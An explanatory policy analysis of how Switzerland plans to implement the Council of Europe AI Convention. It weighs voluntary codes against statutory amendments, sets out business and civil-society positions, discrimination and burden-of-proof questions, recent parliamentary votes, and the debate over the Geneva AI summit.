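The main argument for these measures is speed. *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), a Swiss Federal Administration press release on a meeting that Albert Rösti chaired on 10 February, notes that legislation usually takes several years, while other measures can start sooner. The media and energy industries presented ideas for regulating themselves. According to the government, participants from politics, business, universities and civil society broadly welcomed combining law with voluntary measures. Rösti said that companies need room to innovate but that this must not compromise fundamental rights.

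OFCOM presented its first two results on 28 October 2026. One is a report on current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media, based on a survey of all federal agencies. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes it as a stocktake of where authorities work with AI and where the risks lie. The report can help the drafters see which problems the sectors are already dealing with, but it imposes no duties.

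The other is a guide, which OFCOM calls a toolkit, for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It offers ready-made text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up a voluntary commitment. This should make it easier for a small trade association without a legal department to adopt a code, while a large bank could choose more detailed text. The associations will decide whether their codes contain anything that can be checked.

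### What a code can do for a treaty duty

Voluntary measures suit some of the Convention's duties well. For example, states need only promote the reliability of AI systems, and codes and technical standards can contribute a lot to that. The Convention's explanatory report also mentions standards as a way to show organisations how to carry out an impact assessment. Some Swiss sectors already have voluntary measures, such as the Swiss Press Council's guidelines on AI in journalism.

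Codes are much less suitable where the Convention requires rights and remedies. Suppose an insurance association adopted a code requiring its members to test their hiring software for bias every year. The test might catch the problem with older applicants before the accountant applied, perhaps years before a law took effect. But insurers outside the association would not have to follow the code, and members could leave. The accountant would normally have no legal claim against a member for ignoring the code. An association also cannot give a supervisor the legal powers and independence that Article 26 requires.

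The state can make codes and standards more effective by linking them to the law. The FOJ distinguishes self-regulation, in which private organisations set their own rules, from co-regulation, in which the state takes an active part. For instance, a law could require an impact assessment and leave the method to a technical standard. It could also make a particular standard binding by referring to it, require companies to keep up with the "state of the art", or have a public authority approve an industry's code.

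Swiss data protection law provides for codes of conduct and certification, but no such mechanism exists for AI. The FOJ says the justice department has to settle the legal effect of codes and standards as part of its work on the draft. Until it does, an association that adopts a code based on OFCOM's guide cannot know whether following the code will count towards complying with the future law.

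## Who supports the approach, who criticises it, and on what grounds?

The main Swiss business federation, economiesuisse, and AlgorithmWatch CH, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on algorithms, both oppose putting everything into one AI statute. In *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024), published three months before the government's decision, AlgorithmWatch CH wrote that a single "AI law" would hardly be the right way to protect fundamental rights and democracy. It wanted targeted measures in different fields, together with rules for all sectors, and urged Switzerland to ratify the Convention and implement it ambitiously. The two organisations disagree about how much the amendments should demand, especially of private companies.

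### Does existing law already do most of the work?

economiesuisse welcomed the decision the same day in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025). It considers many Swiss laws "AI-ready" and wants lawmakers to correct only specific gaps. It also wants Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's, so that exporters face no new barriers, but it rejects a copy of the EU AI Act.

Herzog and Ritscher (2023) set out the reasoning in *KI in der Schweiz*, an earlier economiesuisse paper. Most Swiss statutes are technology-neutral, meaning they regulate conduct whatever tool people use. A company that misleads its customers breaks the law on unfair competition whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the advertisement. Herzog and Ritscher also argued that nobody can define AI precisely in law, and that an AI statute would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. But they saw open questions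 in some fields, such as whether the product liability law covers AI systems.

The argument about definitions is much weaker now, because the Convention, the EU and the OECD use very similar wording. The argument about outdated laws has held up better, since the EU had to rework its draft AI Act heavily after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and has already amended the finished law.

The claim that existing law is nearly sufficient is harder to defend. Herzog and Ritscher expected the Convention to require few changes, but cautioned that its final text was not yet available. The Federal Office of Justice later found gaps in several areas. economiesuisse's 2025 statement quotes the overview report's remark that technology-neutral law is in principle "a stable foundation", but omits the report's conclusion that the existing framework could not satisfactorily meet the government's three aims.

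Business groups also point to what Switzerland could lose. In a newsletter, *Künstliche Intelligenz gescheit regeln*, economiesuisse cites an estimate, from a study it published with Google, that intensive use of AI could add 80 to 85 billion francs a year to Swiss GDP. The estimate does not show how much of that gain Switzerland would lose if, for example, employers had to test their hiring software for bias.

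Swico, the association of the Swiss digital industry, warns in its review of Parliament's spring session, *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2026* (2026), that any additional digital regulation can weaken Switzerland as a place for innovation. It wants the government to look for rules to remove, but it also asks for legal certainty in some areas, including the training of AI on large amounts of data.

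Neither association has a draft to respond to yet, but judging by their principles, both would probably oppose a general AI statute or an EU-style list of high-risk systems. They would also have reason to oppose the wider implementation that officials outlined, which would place heavier duties on companies. Herzog and Ritscher warn against excessive transparency requirements, since human decisions can also be opaque and rest on unconscious prejudice.

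AL Zürich, a small left-wing party in Zurich, also criticised the decision. Its *Mehr Mut bei der Regulation von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) called it a step in the right direction but "too hesitant and too short-sighted". The party argued that the power of the large technology companies required much firmer action.

### What must companies do under the Convention?

Florent Thouvenin, a law professor at the University of Zurich, reads the treaty's demands on companies very narrowly. Only one fundamental right, to equal pay for women and men, clearly binds private parties in Switzerland. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, Thouvenin (2026) therefore concludes that the Convention requires Swiss rules for private parties only where that right is at stake or where their activities affect the functioning of democracy. He thinks the democracy condition in practice covers only the media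 and large online platforms. On this reading, Switzerland could ratify the Convention without imposing any new duty on the insurer whose software marked down the accountant.

Thouvenin's reading is probably too narrow. Article 3 requires states to address the risks of private AI use, and it does not limit this duty to cases in which one private party can invoke a constitutional right against another. If each country's constitutional doctrine determined which private uses were covered, the treaty could require a great deal of companies in one state and almost nothing of those in another. However, the minimal implementation that officials outlined limits companies' duties in a way similar to Thouvenin's.

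Thouvenin nevertheless wants Parliament to do more than he thinks the treaty requires. He proposes several amendments and no separate AI law:

| Proposal | Law | Does the Convention require it, in his view? |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms and search engines disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations | Planned platform law | Yes |
| Large platforms label inauthentic content on political or social issues after someone reports it | Planned platform law | Probably |
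| People can recognise when they are dealing with a machine | Data Protection Act | For companies, only in rare cases |
| Rights concerning fully automated decisions also cover "essentially" automated ones | Data Protection Act | No |
| Companies may normally train AI on personal data if they take sufficient measures to prevent its extraction from the model | Data Protection Act | No |

The last proposal would give Swico much of the legal certainty it wants. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) and Thouvenin disagree about whether the Convention requires the proposal on automated decisions. The FOJ reads Article 14 as requiring that people be able to contest decisions based largely on AI, while Thouvenin finds no requirement in the Convention to extend the Swiss rules.

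He supports the extension because of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a computer's recommendation even when their own judgement would reveal a mistake. But he rejects the broader term "partly automated" because software now plays some role in so many business decisions that companies would have to inform people about many cases in which a human really did decide.

The accountant would benefit from Thouvenin's wording, because the recruiter simply invited the ten applicants with the highest scores. If the recruiter had skimmed all 300 applications with the scores beside them, the insurer could argue that a person had made the decision. Either way, the accountant might never hear of the software, because companies usually meet the current duty to inform with a general notice in their privacy policy, which most people do not read. Thouvenin considers this reasonable, since anyone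 interested can read the policy and then ask about their own case.

He also opposes a general duty to label AI-generated content, which the FOJ had thought might be sensible. People and machines now produce much content together, so he sees no workable line between human and AI work. He argues that the danger comes from deception, whatever technique produced it. This argument is persuasive, since a photograph altered by hand can mislead voters just as well. His alternative is weaker, because platforms would need to act only when someone reports the content. A fake video of a politician could reach many voters in the last days before a vote while the platform was still checking it.

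### Discrimination and the burden of proof

In September 2024 AlgorithmWatch CH appealed to the government to make protection against discrimination a priority in future AI rules. Forty-five organisations, more than 70 people from academia and business, and members of both chambers of Parliament from six parties joined the appeal. The government later put non-discrimination on its list of subjects for the draft, but most of AlgorithmWatch CH's specific demands remain open. The group wants Parliament to extend protection against discrimination to private actors and make impact assessments compulsory. It also wants a lower burden of proof and collective legal action for victims.

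Herzog and Ritscher would answer that personality rights already offer some protection and that well-trained AI can be less prejudiced than people. They also insist on freedom of contract, which lets companies tailor their offers to individual customers. Lawmakers could meet this concern by allowing differences that companies can objectively justify, such as a higher life insurance premium for an older customer. An employer can know whether its software is unprejudiced only by testing it, which is a reason for the assessments AlgorithmWatch CH wants.

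The burden of proof could matter more to the accountant than the wording of a ban. If it were lighter, the accountant might only need to show that discrimination was plausible, and the insurer would then have to show that age played no unjustified role. The Gender Equality Act already works this way for pay and dismissal, though not for hiring. But employers whose software is fair would also have to test it and keep records in case somebody sued.

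Two of the federal administration's own advisory commissions support reform. *Algorithmische Diskriminierung*, from the Federal Commission against Racism (EKR), presents a legal opinion by Thouvenin and Nadja Braun Binder of the University of Basel, who found a great need for action to protect people in Switzerland against discrimination by algorithms. Thouvenin thinks the treaty requires little of companies but still considers Swiss protection against discrimination inadequate. The EKR and a second federal commission called on the government and Parliament to commit themselves to non-discriminatory AI. In *Empfehlungen Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, written after Switzerland had signed the Convention, the two commissions noted that concrete legislation was still missing and becoming more urgent.

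AlgorithmWatch CH makes two further demands that fit poorly with the government's plan. It wants to ban certain uses of AI, including biometric identification in public spaces, most emotion recognition, and social scoring by public authorities or companies. It calls bans a last resort but would extend them to the sale and export of the technology. It also wants Parliament to put the important rules into statutes rather than leave too much to industry-dominated standards bodies. economiesuisse takes almost the opposite view and praises the government for planning industry agreements alongside the legislation.

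AlgorithmWatch CH wants public registers of the systems that public authorities use, and impact assessments for the authorities' fully and partly automated decisions. These demands should meet less resistance, because business groups have little reason to oppose duties that fall on the state and even the minimal implementation could include a register for public bodies.

### What has Parliament done so far?

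Members of Parliament have mostly dealt with AI one problem at a time. Marcel Dobler of the FDP, the centre-right Liberals, submitted a motion in 2023 to clarify legal uncertainties and promote innovation, which Herzog and Ritscher cited as a good example. Other members wanted a moratorium on certain uses or rules closer to the EU's. The Wasserfallen initiative of June 2023, which predates the Convention, called for data protection law to cover partly automated decisions made with AI.

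Swico's review shows how varied the subjects had become by spring 2026:

- **Training data.** The National Council, the larger chamber, voted by 125 to 61 to have the government examine how to improve access to good data for training AI. The proposal came from Katja Christ, a Green Liberal, and the government supported it.
- **Jobs and taxes.** The same chamber voted by 100 to 88 for a study of how AI will affect the labour market and tax revenue, against the government's advice. Swico fears a "robot tax".
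- **Manipulated images.** Parliament instructed the government to produce a strategy against the misuse of people's images. Fabio Regazzi of the Centre party had proposed it, and Swico was opposed.
- **Copyright.** The National Council sent a bill on payments to media companies back to the government, to be combined with work on a motion by Petra Gössi (FDP) on protecting intellectual property from misuse by AI.

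These votes suggest that Parliament is willing to overrule the government when an AI problem is concrete enough. They are weak evidence of how the parties will treat the bill on the Convention, and an individual member's motion does not commit a party.

The government gave its most useful hint about the draft when it answered a question from Matthias Michel, an FDP member of the Council of States, the smaller chamber. He had asked what Switzerland could learn from the EU's efforts to simplify its digital laws. The government replied that these efforts had no effect on Switzerland, but it promised "lean" AI legislation. Swico welcomed the promise but found the rest of the answer disappointing. AlgorithmWatch CH would have reason to worry about that promise, since a lean law could easily leave out the new duties it wants for companies.

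### Severe risks and the Geneva summit

A separate criticism concerns international rules. In July 2026, after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Federal Councillor Albert Rösti said Switzerland wanted only "minimal" international governance of AI. According to Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026), he said it was up to the UN to propose such rules and the industry should have a system for certifying companies' good practice. Rösti does not want the final message of the next global AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027, to focus on the threats. Two days before the July remarks, he had said AI governance must put people at the centre, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

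Politicians from across the parties oppose this line. By October, members of the National Council from all parliamentary groups were demanding that the summit focus on global AI risks, as Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Linda De Ventura of the Social Democrats (SP) and 14 co-signatories went further and submitted a motion that would require the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from especially capable AI.

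The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still adopt it. Rösti has a practical argument for modest ambitions. He says the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI capacity, and Switzerland cannot make either country sign anything. But a host government influences a summit's agenda more than its outcome, so this is a weak reason to give the threats little prominence.

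Even a generous implementation of the Convention would not satisfy De Ventura, because controlling the most capable systems would require commitments from the countries that build them.

### One law or several amendments?

*Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz* (Thouvenin and Volz, 2024) makes the most detailed case against copying the EU AI Act. The Act adds general requirements for AI to existing rules for particular products, and the two can overlap or contradict each other. Thouvenin and Volz also expect the high compliance costs to favour large technology companies over smaller competitors. They conclude that Switzerland would have to amend its other laws even if it copied the Act, because a company can meet every requirement of the Act and still discriminate. The official overview report reaches the same conclusion. The EU's later decision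 to leave AI in machinery to the machinery rules supports their point about duplication.

Their argument does not rule out a much shorter Swiss act. An act with only a duty to assess risks and a few transparency rules would duplicate little, because Swiss law has no general AI duties of this kind.

Thouvenin's proposals illustrate two problems with separate amendments. First, he would put the duty to reveal that a person is dealing with a machine into the Data Protection Act, even though it would also apply to machines that process no personal data, such as a robot waiter. He admits that this is unsatisfactory but sees no other law where it would fit. Second, two of his proposals depend on whether and when the planned platform law passes, and that law is a separate draft with its own opponents. If Parliament or the voters rejected it, Switzerland would have to find another place for duties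 that he thinks the Convention requires or probably requires.

Herzog and Ritscher suggest avoiding the timing problem with a single AI bill that changes several existing laws. Parliament passed a bill of this kind to regulate blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and it won broad support. An AI version would let members see all the changes together and bring them into force at the same time. It would be harder to write, however, because the blockchain bill mainly concerned financial and commercial law, while AI also affects hiring, policing and medicine.

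A single AI law would be poorly suited to discrimination. If Parliament banned age discrimination only when AI was involved, a job applicant could sue over the software's score but not over a recruiter who rejected the same application for the same reason. A change to general discrimination law would cover both cases, which is why AlgorithmWatch CH wants rules that address a system's effects, whatever the technology. A common rule makes more sense for impact assessments, because a bank and a hospital need to ask many of the same questions before they use a system: whom it could harm, how they would notice, and who can stop it. A common rule would also avoid the uneven timing that federal offices warned about.
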